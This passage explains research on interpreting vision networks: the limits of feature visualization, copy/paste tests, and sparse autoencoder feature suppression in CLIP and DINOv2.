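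Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. The result is serious because the middle layers supposedly detect textures and parts of objects, and a good picture of a cat should share these with photographs of cats. The rise near the end is less reassuring than it seems, since the search optimized the image for a unit in the last layer. However, the experiment tested only one visualization method on one network. Images made with a generator might do better, which the same check could test.

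### What a maximum can reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also proved limits on how well such images let a person predict a unit's output. A person who is given the images that produce the unit's highest and lowest outputs, along with both values, can guess the midpoint for any new image and be wrong by at most half the range. The researchers proved that, for neural networks in general, no other way of using this information guarantees a smaller error.

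Two linear scores show why. Let each of two pixels range from 0 to 1, and compare

0.99x₁ + 0.01x₂ and 0.01x₁ + 0.99x₂

Both scores have their maximum, 1, at (1, 1) and their minimum, 0, at (0, 0). Perfect feature visualization would therefore give identical results for both. But for the image (1, 0), the first score is 0.99 and the second is 0.01.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but an image can still suggest a true hypothesis. In the example, testing the single image (1, 0) reveals which score is which. A copy/paste test does the same with natural objects. It would expose the donut illusion, because pasting donuts into photographs would not raise the altered unit's output. But it could not reveal that the unit responds to feathers, because the visualization never showed them.

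In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos and colleagues similarly suggest using visualizations to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it, and always combining them with other methods, including real images from a dataset. They add that people can manipulate explanations based on real images too.

Other research supports using real images, including Borowski and colleagues' *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Geirhos and colleagues also cite studies, including some by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which people often struggled to make sense of synthesized images.

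Casper and colleagues mainly reply that real images can reveal only what the collection contains. Someone looking through unaltered ImageNet photographs won't find one with a smiley emoji pasted onto it, but a search can construct the emoji from the classifier's gradient. SNAFUE is a compromise that searches with synthetic patches but shows people photographs, so it still depends on having the right photograph in its collection.

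### Removing a feature inside the network

Copy/paste tests add an object to the image. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) instead remove a feature from the network's internal activations and check whether its answer changes.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector x as a longer list of features f, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds x from that list. Training minimizes

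‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fⱼ|

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector and λ sets how strongly training favours zeros. In one experiment, Stevens and colleagues used 24,576 features for the activations of a CLIP vision transformer, which have 768 numbers for each patch of the image. To find out what a feature represents, they looked at the real image patches that activated it most.

For the test, they change some features from f to f′, rebuild the vector, and add back whatever the autoencoder had originally failed to reproduce. If the columns of W are the directions that belong to the features, the new activation is

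x′ = x + W(f′ − f)

Changing one feature from 3 to 0 subtracts three times its direction from x and leaves everything else in x unchanged. The autoencoder's reconstruction errors are the same before and after, so they cannot cause the change in the answer.

When the researchers suppressed a feature they had named "blue feathers" in a photograph of a blue jay, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. In a second model, DINOv2, which learned from images without text, they suppressed a "sand" feature across a whole picture. A classifier that labels each region then relabeled the sandy areas as "earth, ground" and "water", while the labels for other areas stayed nearly the same.

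The name of a feature can still be wrong. One DINOv2 feature responded to several pictures of Brazil, but the ImageNet images that activated it most showed lamps. Someone who had seen only the Brazil pictures might have called it a Brazil feature. Suppressing a feature shows that its direction matters to the answer, but doesn't confirm that its name is right.

The evidence so far is mostly individual examples, and a person still has to find the features by hand. A useful control would be to subtract a random vector of the same length, which would show how easily any disturbance of that size changes the classifier's answer.

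Stevens and colleagues worked with ordinary photographs, but researchers could use the same intervention on an adversarial patch. This would be a more direct test than the traffic light, a natural object that only resembles part of the patch. If a feature for bright round objects were active on the bee patch, they could suppress it and see whether the classifier still output "fly". If the output returned to "bee", the balls would probably be responsible, but if it stayed at "fly", the patch would have to be working at least partly through something else.
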